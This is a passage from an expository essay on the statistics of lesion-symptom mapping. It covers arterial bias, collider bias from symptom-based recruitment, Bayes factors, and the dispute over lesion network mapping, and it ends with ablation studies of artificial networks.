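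However, larger samples do not improve every measure of success. When the sample grew from 32 to 128 patients in simulations by Ivanova and colleagues, the average displacement improved from 10.2 to 8.7 mm, but the average Dice coefficient worsened from 0.10 to 0.05. With more patients, more voxels around the true region became significant, so the centre of the map became more accurate while its outline became less accurate. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether more data helped, depending on which measure they used.

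On balance, the evidence favours multivariate methods for large samples with reliable scores. In a study of 50 or 100 patients, VLSM with a strict threshold and a correction for lesion size does about as well as most of the multivariate methods tested against it. That conclusion would change if an independent group reproduced deep lesion mapping's advantage in small samples with more varied rules for the deficit.

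### Unstable maps

Multivariate maps can also mislead when two neighbouring voxels are damaged in exactly the same patients. Moore and colleagues explain that some multivariate methods keep one voxel and arbitrarily discard the other, because the second adds no information. A reader of the map might then conclude that the discarded voxel doesn't matter. VLSM largely avoids this problem because it gives both voxels the same value.

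How the weight is divided between the two voxels depends on the penalty. Suppose their weights must add up to 1. A ridge penalty is smallest when each voxel gets 0.5, because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, whereas giving all the weight to one voxel makes the penalty 1. Each voxel then looks half as important as it would alone. A lasso penalty is the same however the weight is divided, so the division depends on details of the software. If the voxels differ in only one or two patients, which voxel gets more weight depends on those patients, and a new sample could reverse the result.

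Researchers can measure this instability without knowing the true map. When analysing real language scores, Ivanova and colleagues ran each method on 100 random subsamples, each containing three-quarters of their 168 patients, and compared the results with the map from the full group. Analysts can also keep only the locations that a model selects in most subsamples, which removes many selected by chance.

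A stable map can still be wrong. With a lasso penalty of 15, the model in the 100-patient example keeps b and drops the critical area. It would do the same in most subsamples, because predicting from b incurs the smallest penalty in nearly all of them.

Ivanova and colleagues recommend running both kinds of analysis and treating a location that is significant in both as a robust result, but the same problem affects this advice. Their check is better than running two versions of VLSM, because a multivariate model might attribute the deficit to the critical area instead of b. But in the example, VLSM and a heavily penalised regression both put the peak at b. Agreement between the two is more convincing when the sample includes enough patients who have damage to one suspected location but not the other. A researcher can count those patients before running either analysis.

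## What can no analysis recover from a non-random sample?

If that count is zero, no method can separate the two locations. Take the example of 100 patients and remove the 10 who lost only b. Everyone who lost b has now also lost exactly one part of the critical area A, and everyone who kept b has kept all of A. In each of the remaining 90 patients,

$$b_i = a_{1i} + a_{2i} + a_{3i}$$

A model that gives each part of A a weight of 1 − *t*, and b a weight of *t*, therefore makes the same predictions for every value of *t*:

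$$(1-t)(a_{1i} + a_{2i} + a_{3i}) + t\,b_i = b_i$$

With *t* = 0 only the critical area matters, and with *t* = 1 only b does. Every model from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 correctly predicts the results for all 90 patients.

Statisticians call an effect identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. The separate effects of a1 and b are not identifiable here, and even 9,000 patients with the same patterns of damage would not constrain *t* any further. The sum of the two weights is identifiable, because it is 1 for every value of *t*. A researcher can conclude that losing a1 and b together causes the deficit, but cannot tell which of them is responsible.

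The software will still produce a map. A very weak ridge penalty picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives 0.25 to each part of A and 0.75 to b. A very weak lasso penalty puts all the weight on b. Both maps peak in the wrong place, and the penalty alone determines which solution is chosen. Bayesian methods combine the data with prior assumptions, but Xu and colleagues note that voxels always damaged together remain "indissociable", so any preference between them has to come from those assumptions.

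In real samples, many voxels are damaged in exactly the same patients as other voxels. *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping* (2016) calls a group of such voxels a patch, and estimates from informal comparisons that a typical data set may have only a tenth as many patches as voxels. The voxels in a patch are probably neighbours in most cases, so the main loss is fine spatial detail.

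But counting patches understates the problem. In the 90 patients, no two of the four locations have identical damage, and b correlates at only 0.38 with each part of A. A researcher who compared locations in pairs would miss the dependence, which appears only when b is compared with all three parts at once.

If one patient had lost only b, the effect of b would be identifiable, but the estimate would depend on that one person. With noisy scores, it would be nearly three times as uncertain as with 10 such patients. Recruiting more patients helps only if strokes sometimes damage b alone, which the layout of the arteries may prevent.

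### Regions that strokes rarely damage

A region can also be missing from a map because too few strokes damaged it. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian lesion-deficit inference with Bayes factor mapping*, point out that strokes rarely damage areas near the midline of the brain, so stroke studies may have missed a role for these areas in spatial neglect. Similarly, if only two or three patients in a sample had damage to the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe, the map would probably be blank there whether or not the function being studied depended on it.

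Minimum-overlap rules, which drop voxels damaged in too few patients, produce many of these blanks. Sperber and colleagues consider such a rule unavoidable but accept that the exact minimum is partly arbitrary. They required damage in at least five patients. In simulated studies of 50 or 100 patients, this often excluded between one third and two thirds of the left hemisphere, even though they had mirrored all right-sided lesions onto the left to increase overlap.

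Voxels that pass the rule may still get a very weak test. Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between patients with and without damage at a voxel, it is roughly

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1/n_{\text{damaged}} + 1/n_{\text{intact}}}} - z_c\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z_c* is the significance threshold. In simulations with 183 stroke patients by Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026), in *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, the threshold after correction for multiple tests averaged 4.15. With that threshold and sample size, the formula gives these chances of detecting a difference of one standard deviation:

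| Patients with damage at the voxel | Power |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 40 | 93% |

The 2026 study tested every voxel damaged in at least four patients, so at some of them it would almost always have missed an effect of this size. Even with that low minimum, it could test only about 250 cm³ of tissue, less than a quarter of the brain.

A power map shows this probability at each voxel, so readers can see where a blank is informative. Sperber and colleagues (2023) say such maps are rare in the literature because they require an extra analysis that only some software offers. But a power map doesn't show whether a voxel can be separated from its neighbours. In the 100-patient example, power at b is excellent, but the effect VLSM detects there is false.

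### Evidence that a region does not matter

A non-significant result could mean that a region has no effect or that the study had too little data. A Bayes factor can distinguish between these. It compares how probable the observed scores are under each possibility:

$$BF = \frac{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{damage has an effect})}{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{damage has no effect})}$$

By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is at least moderate evidence for an effect, one below 1/3 is at least moderate evidence against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. *The neuroanatomy of visual extinction following right hemisphere brain damage* interprets a Bayes factor of 15 as meaning that an effect is 15 times more likely than no effect. This is true only if the two were equally likely beforehand.

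*Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome* used a Bayes factor to test whether damage to BA 44, part of Broca's area, helped explain long-term speech problems after accounting for damage to part of the arcuate fasciculus, total lesion size and several other variables. The factor was 0.116, so the speech scores were more than eight times as probable if BA 44 damage had no effect of its own. Someone who began with even odds would still give BA 44 about a 10% chance of mattering. This is much more informative than a non-significant p-value, which would have left the question open.

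However, evidence of no effect builds up slowly. In the 2023 simulations, some Bayes factors in favour of an effect exceeded 10¹⁰⁰, but none fell below about 0.13, even with 300 patients. The number of patients with damage at a voxel also limits how low the factor can go. Under the default assumptions for a Bayesian t-test, a voxel damaged in 5 of 300 patients cannot produce a factor below 0.40, even if patients with and without damage there have the same average score. At least nine patients must have damage there before the factor can fall below 1/3. Bayesian analysis therefore can't show that a rarely damaged region is irrelevant, but it does keep researchers from treating a blank on the map as evidence that it is.

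Sperber and colleagues also found correct evidence of no effect at 10 to 20% more of the irrelevant voxels when they used Bayesian general linear models instead of Bayesian t-tests. One reason may be that the linear models' prior assumptions allow for larger effects where fewer patients have damage, which makes a null result at a rarely damaged voxel look stronger. However, the linear models occasionally produced evidence of no effect inside the true region, which the t-tests almost never did.

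Neither version corrects for voxels being damaged together, because both test one voxel at a time. In simulated samples of 100 patients, the linear models found false evidence for an effect at 19.5% of irrelevant voxels. Sperber and colleagues reduced this to 6.5% by correcting for lesion size only at voxels where evidence for an effect had already appeared, but the rate was still higher than that of VLSM with a permutation threshold.

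### Patients selected by their symptoms

Suppose damage to region A causes a speech deficit and damage to region B causes a different symptom. Among 400 stroke patients, half have damage to each region, independently of the other. So 100 patients have damage to both regions, 100 only to A, 100 only to B, and 100 to neither. Half of the patients with damage to B have the speech deficit, and so do half of the patients without damage to B.

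Now suppose a study recruits only patients with symptoms, which leaves out the 100 who lost neither region. Of the 200 patients with damage to B, half still have the speech deficit. But all 100 patients whose B is intact have it, because they qualified for the study only through damage to A. Damage to B therefore appears to halve the risk of a speech deficit.

This is an example of collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* defines a collider as a variable that two others influence. Recruitment is the collider here because damage to either region makes it more likely. Epidemiologists have known it for decades as Berkson's bias, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes as a spurious negative association between unrelated risk factors in samples of hospital patients.

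A multivariate analysis would avoid the error in this case. Damage to A completely determines the speech deficit, so once the model includes A, damage to B makes no difference. But suppose that damage to A causes the deficit in only half of patients, perhaps because the others rely more on the right hemisphere for speech:

| Damage | Strokes | Recruited | Recruited patients with the speech deficit |
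|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| A only | 100 | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| B only | 100 | 100 | 0 (0%) |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | none recruited |

Damage to B now appears protective even among patients with damage to A. The evidence against this would come from the 50 people with damage to A and no symptoms, who are not in the study. Adding more brain regions to the model cannot replace their missing data.

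*How object naming dissociates from repetition and comprehension impairments* analysed 382 patients with left-hemisphere strokes who scored in the impaired range on at least one of five language tasks. A patient who did well on four tasks was therefore included only if they were impaired on the fifth. This rule alone makes the five impairments look more separate from one another than they are among all stroke patients. *Dissociable contributions of frontal and temporal brain regions to basic semantic composition* excluded a participant because they had no diagnosed aphasia. By contrast, *Dissociating reading and auditory comprehension in persons with aphasia* included eight stroke survivors without aphasia to provide more variation and some control.

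Patients with very mild or very severe strokes are the most likely to be missing. The pooled database in *Sex Differences in Poststroke Cognitive Impairment* requires a scan showing the infarct that caused the symptoms, which excludes people who have had only silent strokes (those without noticeable symptoms). *Multivariate lesion symptom mapping for predicting trajectories of recovery from aphasia* evaluated 1,055 patients with suitable strokes. Only 354 met every criterion and consented, and the analysis used the 217 who had aphasia, about one in five of those evaluated. The study excluded patients who were unconscious with a grave prognosis, as well as most infarcts smaller than 1 cm³.

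Other studies exclude people because their deficits are severe. *Post-stroke lesion correlates of errors in verbal and spatial production tasks* left out patients with large cortical infarcts if they had obvious severe aphasia or neglect. *Distinguishing the effect of lesion load from tract disconnection* excluded those with severe comprehension or cognitive deficits. A patient who can't understand the instructions can't take most tests, but excluding these patients weakens the effect the study is meant to detect. Suppose 40 patients have damage to the critical area, half of them score 0 out of 10 and half score 6, and everyone else scores 10. The average difference is 7 points. If the study excludes everyone who scores 0, the difference falls to 4.

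Excluding patients with a particular symptom can also reduce coverage. The 2026 study by Sperber and colleagues left out people with aphasia so that language problems would not affect the other tests. As a result, 56.3% of the strokes were in the right hemisphere, 36.1% in the left, and the rest in both.

The choice of patients can greatly change the results. *Bayesian evidence for the neural dissociation between finger and hand imitation skills* mapped difficulty in imitating hand gestures in several groups drawn from the same patients. In the full sample, the Bayes factor for an effect of damage to the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, was 326. In a subsample limited to isolated deficits, it was about 4.8 million, despite there being fewer patients. In a subsample with shared deficits, no region reached the study's threshold of 20. Removing patients with both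 deficits makes the contrast cleaner, but it also removes the lesions that damage the tissue for both skills, so the larger Bayes factor is not necessarily the better estimate.

Studies can exclude far fewer people. *Right and left neglect are not anatomically homologous* used a continuous series of stroke survivors from 38 British hospitals and excluded only those who could not concentrate for 10 minutes. The tests were designed for people with aphasia, and in a representative sample of 208 survivors, poor comprehension prevented only 6.7% from doing the main neglect task.

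### The dispute over multivariate models

Sperber (2020) argues in *Rethinking causality and data complexity in brain lesion-behaviour inference* that no algorithm that ignores causes, including multivariate models, can overcome the bias from lesion anatomy. He warns that multivariate models may even find false "paradoxical" effects. Martin, Josse and Thirion (2020) reply in *Multivariate analysis is sufficient for lesion-behaviour mapping* that suitable multivariate methods are enough when only one region affects the score and no additional clinical data are available. They consider this situation common because public data sets very often lack general health data. Both papers support their claims with simulated deficits in publicly available lesions, and Sperber accepts that such simulations have limited realism.

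The argument for multivariate methods is simple when only one region, A, matters. Damage to b is linked to the deficit only because the same blocked artery also damages A, so comparing patients with the same damage to A removes the link. The model needs an accurate measure of damage to A and some patients who lost only one of the two regions, but it needs no information about arteries.

With two critical regions, an ordinary regression can go wrong in a surprising way. Suppose damage to either A or C is enough to cause a deficit. Large strokes damage A, C and an irrelevant region b, while smaller strokes damage only A or only C. The patients then fall into four groups:

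| Damage | Deficit |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A, C and b | 1 |

A regression that adds up the effects of the three regions fits these patients perfectly, with weights of 1 for A, 1 for C and −1 for b. According to this model, damage to b improves performance. A model with an extra term for losing both A and C would also fit perfectly and give b a weight of zero. But b is damaged in exactly the patients who lost both A and C, so the data can't show which model is right. If only one region mattered, the model would not need the extra term.

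Assuming that only one region matters is risky when several do. In the 90 patients outside the b-only group, damage to b predicts every deficit, while damage to no single part of A does. A researcher who treated a1, a2 and a3 as separate regions and assumed that only one region mattered would have to choose b.

The condition about clinical data is the other point of disagreement. Sperber emphasises that behaviour after a stroke has causes other than the location of the lesion, and researchers can't adjust for causes that the data set doesn't record. Suppose older patients have more strokes at an irrelevant location j and also do worse on the test for reasons unrelated to the stroke. Of 100 younger patients, 20 have damage at j, and the failure rate is 10% with or without that damage. Of 100 older patients, 60 have damage at j, and the failure rate is 40% with or without it. Overall, 33% of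 patients with damage at j fail, compared with 20% of those without it. Adjusting for damage elsewhere in the brain does not remove this difference unless that damage happens to indicate the patient's age.

Martin and colleagues could reply that they claim to remove only the bias from lesion anatomy, and that this error comes from age. That is fair, but someone reading the map would still think j mattered.

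The 2026 study by Sperber and colleagues suggests that such links are plausible. Age, sex and high blood pressure were each at least weakly correlated with damage in several parts of the brain. Sex had the weakest correlations of the three, with a maximum of 0.23. The study did not establish whether these were lasting patterns or chance features of its 183 patients. In simulations where each variable affected the score, adjusting for age improved the map's overlap with the true region, but adjusting for sex or high blood pressure did not.

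Sperber and colleagues conclude that researchers can hardly specify the causal relations among so many variables. This objection applies more strongly to adjusting for clinical variables than to including every voxel in a model. With voxels, the damage comes before the deficit, and it is usually reasonable to assume that a blocked artery damages them together, rather than one voxel damaging another. The simulations by Sperber and colleagues also tested one voxel at a time, so they are not evidence against the claim by Martin and colleagues.

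Sperber's general claim is too strong. An ordinary regression uses no causal knowledge, yet it gave b a weight of zero in the original 100-patient example. Martin and colleagues are right that this can work, but a researcher studying a real deficit usually doesn't know that a single region causes it. Their result is of little help for a function like spatial attention, which many researchers think depends on a network. Their conditions also don't cover selecting patients by symptoms, which can bias a multivariate model even when only one region matters.

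### Which other data would help?

Small lesions are the most direct way to separate regions that large strokes damage together. When Sperber and colleagues (2023) analyzed 100 patients from the half of their sample with smaller lesions, the Bayesian maps often separated relevant from irrelevant tissue with only a thin uncertain border. However, small lesions overlap less, so fewer voxels can be tested. Modern treatments that dissolve or remove clots should make small lesions more common, but some studies exclude them. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings*, for example, used 363 patients and required every lesion to be larger than 1 cm³.

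Lesions with other causes can help with separation and coverage, because they don't follow the arteries in the same way. *Dissociable contributions of frontal and temporal brain regions to basic semantic composition* included bleeds as well as blocked arteries for this reason, though all its lesions came from blood vessels. Damage from tumours and brain surgery differs more from stroke damage. A surgeon might remove b and leave A intact, which would supply the patients missing from the group of 90. But surgeons try to spare tissue they expect the patient to need, so surgical samples have their own gaps, often in the regions of most interest. Pooling these patients with stroke patients also assumes that losing b has the same effect in both, which may be false if a slow-growing tumour has given other regions time to take over.

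Brain stimulation lets the researcher choose the site, so it can disrupt b while A keeps working. Healthy volunteers can take part, which avoids selection by stroke symptoms. Seghier and Price cite a review that scores natural lesions 4.5 out of 6.5 for the strength of causal evidence, a moderate score compared with targeted stimulation. But stimulation has limited reach, so it can fill few of the gaps in coverage. A null result from stimulation is also weaker evidence than a null result from a lesion, because a brief disturbance may not fully disable the tissue.

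Pooling databases mainly improves coverage. The Meta-VCI-Map consortium, an international group that shares data for lesion mapping, supplied data on 2,343 patients from nine cohorts for *Sex Differences in Poststroke Cognitive Impairment*. If one stroke in 200 damages a region, a study of 100 patients will probably include one such patient or none, while a pool of this size should include about 12. A pool also includes more patients with rare combinations of damage, so it can separate the effects of two regions if strokes occasionally damage one without the other. The gain is limited because cohorts test patients differently. Another three cohorts, with 607 patients, had only short screening tests, so the main analysis could not include them.

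Pooling data from several hospitals doesn't reduce selection bias if every hospital recruits by the same symptoms. Reducing this bias requires the inclusive recruitment that de Haan and Karnath advise, extended to people whose lesion was found on a scan done for another reason. Many of the patients who can't be tested have had a clinical scan. With permission to use those scans, researchers could publish a map of the excluded lesions beside the map of the analysed ones, so that readers could see which kinds of damage the study left out.

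## Does mapping lesions onto brain networks avoid the problem?

Lesion network mapping adds scans of healthy people to the lesion data. It starts from the observation that lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. Neurologists associate hemichorea, a disorder of jerky movements on one side of the body, with damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022), in *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization*, point out that lesions elsewhere can cause it too. VLSM handles such cases badly. They review an alternative, which is to map the symptom to a circuit. If all the scattered sites are connected to one network, disruption of that network might explain the symptom.

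The method does not remove the bias from the arteries. According to a critique published in January 2026, it also adds an error from the healthy scans.

### How to make a network map

1. Place each patient's lesion mask on a standard brain. The tissue it covers is called the seed.
2. Take an fMRI scan of a healthy person at rest, average the signal over the seed, and correlate that average with the signal at every other voxel.
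3. Repeat this for every healthy person in a reference set, often 1,000 people, and combine the results into one map of the seed's connections.
4. Combine the maps of all the patients, either by averaging them or by keeping the voxels connected to most of the lesions, for example at least 75%.

"Connected" here means only that activity in two places tends to rise and fall together. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* gives two reasons for using healthy people. Nobody can measure the connections of dead tissue, and the method needs only a lesion mask from the patient, which researchers can draw from a routine scan.

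Step 3 usually includes a t-test of whether each connection differs from zero, with a threshold such as t = 7. At that threshold, a connection passes if its average is at least 0.22 standard deviations from zero in 1,000 healthy people, or 0.70 in 100. The size of the reference set therefore changes which regions count as connected. Cohen and Fox (2020), in *Reply*, accepted that this size and the threshold were both "researcher degrees-of-freedom", meaning choices left to researchers that may alter the result.

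### Similar maps for unrelated disorders

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, found 201 studies that used or discussed the method, covering 101 conditions. They re-analysed 102 published networks from 72 of these studies. The insula, the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and other frontal areas kept appearing, in up to 74% of the networks.

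Some of the matches are hard to explain medically. The maps for amnesia and psychosis correlated at 0.80. Correlations among the maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and a disturbed sense of controlling one's own actions ranged from 0.62 to 0.89.

Across all the networks, the average correlation was lower, at 0.40 (standard deviation 0.25), ignoring sign. Two maps therefore shared about 22% of their variance on average. Each map correlated at more than 0.6 with about a quarter of the others. The maps were far more similar than one would expect for disorders with so little in common, but these figures don't support the description in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* of a "nearly identical" map for any condition.

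The results for lesions with no common symptom are more damaging. Van den Heuvel and colleagues took the lesions used to map disturbed control of one's actions and moved them to random places, 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original. They also tried to reproduce a map made from the lesions of smokers who lost their addiction after brain damage. A map made from 100 randomly selected lesions from patients with mixed symptoms correlated with it at 0.93, and one made from 100 synthetic lesions correlated with it at 0.71.

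### How one matrix shapes every map

Suppose an atlas divides the brain into *R* regions. The healthy scans then reduce to a single matrix *C*, in which each row lists one region's average connections to all the others. Write each patient's lesion as a row *mₛ*, with 1 divided by the number of damaged regions in each damaged position and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying *mₛ* by *C* picks out the rows for the damaged regions and averages them. For *S* patients, the average map is

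$$\text{map} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} m_s C = \bar{m}\,C$$

where *m̄* is the mean lesion pattern. Studies that use the same healthy scans all use the same *C*, so their maps can differ only because *m̄* differs. Van den Heuvel and colleagues checked this shortcut against standard software on 200 lesions. The maps correlated at 0.96 on average, and the computing time for 50 lesions fell from at least 10 hours to under 10 seconds. The formula is exact for averaging but only approximate when researchers apply a threshold to each map before combining them.

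If the lesions are scattered evenly over the brain, every entry of *m̄* is about 1/*R*, and the map is the average of all the rows of *C*. The map then shows how strongly each region is connected to the rest of the brain, called its degree, and contains no information about the symptom. In simulations, as few as 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, produced maps whose correlation with degree was above 0.62. Of the 102 published networks, 78 correlated significantly with degree.

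Maps can also look alike when the lesions are not scattered evenly. Because *C* is symmetric, we can write it as a sum of separate patterns *uₖ*, each with a strength λ*ₖ*:

$$C = \sum_k \lambda_k u_k u_k^{\top}, \qquad \bar{m}\,C = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(\bar{m}\cdot u_k)\,u_k^{\top}$$

The term in brackets is the amount of pattern *k* in the lesions. The method multiplies it by the pattern's strength, so a strong pattern can dominate the map even if the lesions contain little of it.

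Take a matrix with just two patterns, of strengths 10 and 1. The lesions for one disorder contain 0.5 of the strong pattern and 0.8 of the weak one, and the lesions for another contain 0.5 and −0.8. Cosine similarity measures how far two patterns point the same way, from −1 for opposites to 1 for a perfect match. Before multiplication by *C*, it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.8}{0.5^2 + 0.8^2} = \frac{-0.39}{0.89} = -0.44$$

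The multiplication turns the two lesion patterns into the maps (5, 0.8) and (5, −0.8), whose similarity is

$$\frac{25 - 0.64}{25 + 0.64} = 0.95$$

So the lesions of the two disorders were mostly in different places, yet their network maps look almost the same.

Some studies weight each patient's map by a symptom score instead of taking a plain average. This changes the input lesion pattern, but the analyst still multiplies it by *C*. In the example, the multiplication therefore makes chance differences between patients ten times larger along the strong pattern and leaves those along the weak pattern unchanged.

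### Is anything specific to the symptom left?

Multiplying by *C* makes the difference between the two disorders harder to see but doesn't erase it. Subtracting one map from the other leaves (0, 1.6), which equals the difference between the original lesion patterns. The difference would disappear only if *C* had no weak pattern, or if noise in the scans were large enough to hide it.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that the published networks contain no substantive information of this kind. Nine basic properties of *C*, including degree and the division of the brain into modules, explained 93% of the variance in the maps they could test, and they attribute the rest to noise. That figure can't show that the maps are the same. In the example, two patterns explain both maps completely, but the maps differ because they contain different amounts of the weak pattern. Similarly, maps of the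 visual and motor systems could both be built from the same nine properties.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues' evidence on amnesia has a similar weakness. The amnesia map correlated with degree at only 0.12, but they still count it as a product of the method because maps of this kind correlated at 0.95 or more with the sum of the rows for the damaged regions. The method is supposed to sum those rows, so a high correlation shows only that the software worked.

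Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, replied in a preprint in February 2026. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they reanalysed their own data with statisticians and found the results were specific to each condition. Their main defence is the specificity test, which compares the lesion maps for one symptom with the maps of other lesions. Siddiqi says the critics did not apply this test. Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for the analysis, so readers could easily miss the test's importance.

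Recent studies do use such tests. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury* compared its patients' lesions with 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared 21 lesions that caused bodily symptoms with 97 that did not, and with randomly placed seeds of the same size.

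Van den Heuvel and colleagues answer that a large mixture of control lesions produces a map close to degree, so the specificity test only compares the symptom's map with degree. That comparison is still useful because it removes what any set of lesions would produce. A more serious problem is that lesions can pass the test without sharing a symptom. In a simulation of about 500,000 lesions with no symptom attached, 64% of sets with modest overlap between their lesions (a mean Dice coefficient of 0.16) produced a significant region on both the standard test and the specificity test. With a Dice coefficient above 0.25, 97% did. A significant result therefore shows that the lesions cluster somewhere but not why, and strokes cluster because of the arteries.

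### Comparing the map with random lesions

A null model estimates what a map would look like if the lesions had nothing to do with the symptom. In a commentary on the critique, Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash proposed null models for network maps. Cui, Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea in a May 2026 preprint, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each lesion to a random place while preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions, made a new map, and repeated this 10,000 times. They kept a voxel only if it was connected to more of the real lesions than random placement would explain. This raises the threshold for regions such as the insula, which are connected to most lesions wherever the lesions are.

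| Lesions | Number | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and its relay in the thalamus |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus and cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, a deep structure involved in movement |
| Migraine | 11 | Nothing |
| Mixed symptoms | 100 | Nothing |
| Synthetic lesions | 100 | Nothing |

The last two rows show that the test can reject maps that the older procedure would have accepted. The migraine result is harder to interpret, because 11 locations may be too few to detect a real network.

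The result for visual deficits is less impressive than it looks, because a simple overlap of the lesions might have given much the same answer. Lesions that cause visual deficits tend to be in the visual system, whose parts are strongly connected to each other. A symptom with scattered lesions would test the method better, since the method was designed for that case.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues had already tried null models, with less encouraging results. Even by a lenient standard, 70 of 78 maps did not differ significantly from maps of random synthetic lesions. The researchers also object that random lesions always produce similar maps, so the null model doesn't cover a meaningful range of alternatives.

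I don't find that objection convincing, because small departures from random maps are easier to detect when those maps vary little. Suppose the amount of the weak pattern has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across random lesions. The average over sets of 25 random lesions then has a standard deviation of 0.2. The first disorder in the example has an average of 0.8, which is four standard deviations from the mean for random lesions, even though its map has a similarity of 0.99 with the strong pattern.

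In both studies, some but not all maps pass a comparison with random lesions. The studies differ on how many pass, and Cui and colleagues tested too few conditions to settle the question. Their main results also leave out addiction and neglect, whose published maps closely resembled degree. Until someone applies the same null model to all the published lesion sets, the reasonable course is to treat older maps that lack such a test as unconfirmed.

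### Can clinical results settle the dispute?

Doctors hope to use network maps to choose where to stimulate the brain. Fox told The Transmitter that the most important test of a brain-mapping method is whether it helps patients. At least seven clinical trials based on the method were under way in January 2026, but earlier attempts to relieve symptoms by stimulating networks had produced mixed results.

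A successful trial would matter to patients, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the map was specific to their disorder, because stimulating a highly connected region might help people with many different conditions. To test specificity, a trial would have to compare the target from the disorder's own map with a target chosen by degree alone. Even a specific map would leave open which part of a circuit causes the symptom and whether doctors should excite or inhibit it. Hirabayashi (2026) points out in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that correlations between regions can't answer these questions, and he proposes answering them in animals before clinical trials.

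Predicting symptoms in new patients is a test that is easier to run. Aaron Boes, who helped develop the method, says that his laboratory often predicts symptoms better when it adds network maps. Askham cites a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict deficits after stroke, although researchers who use the method replied that their standard procedure did better on the same data.

Random lesions produce the same shared map, so its appearance in study after study is not evidence that highly connected regions play a part in many disorders. Those regions may still do so, and some researchers suggest that this possibility makes the map interesting in itself.

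### Why each error needs its own control

Unlike arterial bias, which comes from the lesions, the error in network maps comes from the reference data. Even if a disease destroyed regions independently and at random, a network map of many such lesions would resemble a map of degree, meaning how strongly each region is connected overall in the reference data.

Network maps of stroke patients can contain both errors. In the example of 100 patients, each of the 60 with the deficit lost the irrelevant location b and one of the three parts of the critical area. If all four locations are the same size, b has a weight of 0.50 in the mean lesion pattern, and each critical part 0.17. The connections of b therefore contribute as much to the map as those of the whole critical area. If *C* contained no connections between regions, the map would be the old overlap map, with its peak at b.

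Randomly placed lesions share only *C* with the real lesions, so they reveal the error from the reference data but not the role of b. Lesions scattered across the whole brain would rarely include b, so it would appear specific to the deficit. Cui and colleagues' null model has this limitation, because moving a stroke to a random place also removes the influence of the arteries.

To show that b's connections are not specific to the deficit, researchers need stroke patients who have similar arterial damage but not the symptom, such as the 10 patients who lost only b. *Lesion-related epilepsy maps to a common brain network* came closer to this design by comparing the lesions of 76 stroke patients who had epilepsy with 625 control lesions. Such a comparison works only to the extent that the controls' lesions follow the same arteries. If no patient lost b alone, adding healthy people's scans can't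 replace the missing evidence.

A ground-truth simulation with two invented deficits, each dependent on a different network, could test for both errors together. The method would have to tell the deficits apart and find the right network for each.

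## When do ablation studies of artificial networks share the flaw?

A researcher who ablates an artificial network chooses what to remove and can test the same network with and without it. A clean ablation disables one component and leaves all the others in place. Stroke researchers, by contrast, have to compare different people, whose lesions usually differ in many places at once.

In VLSM, other locations damaged along with a given one distort its estimate. When a researcher removes only one component and compares the result with the intact network, the others are intact both times and add no error. When the researcher removes a set *R* of components, every member is missing from one run and present in the other. If their separate effects, β*ₖ*, add up, the measured change is

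$$\Delta_R = \sum_{k \in R} \beta_k$$

Ablating a set of components together measures the true effect of removing the set, but it doesn't show how much each component contributed. If removing two components lowers accuracy by 30 points, one may account for all 30, or each may account for 15.

Researchers repeat the stroke studies' mistake if they remove several components together and attribute the effect to one of them. They can also miss a component's role if they never remove it, or never remove it together with the right other components. Readers can check a reported ablation for both errors by asking what else the researchers removed with the component and what they never removed.

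### One transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out an unusually clean ablation study on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

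A researcher could conclude that some of the chip's transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and are not specific to any game.

Jonas and Kording removed each transistor on its own, so their study avoids the error that arteries cause in lesion mapping. Their causal claim is sound, since the chip can't start Donkey Kong without the transistor in question. But calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" is wrong, because starting a game requires many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also didn't test any of the roughly 6.2 million pairs of transistors, so some of the 1,565 that seemed unnecessary may compensate for one another's removal.

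### Components removed together

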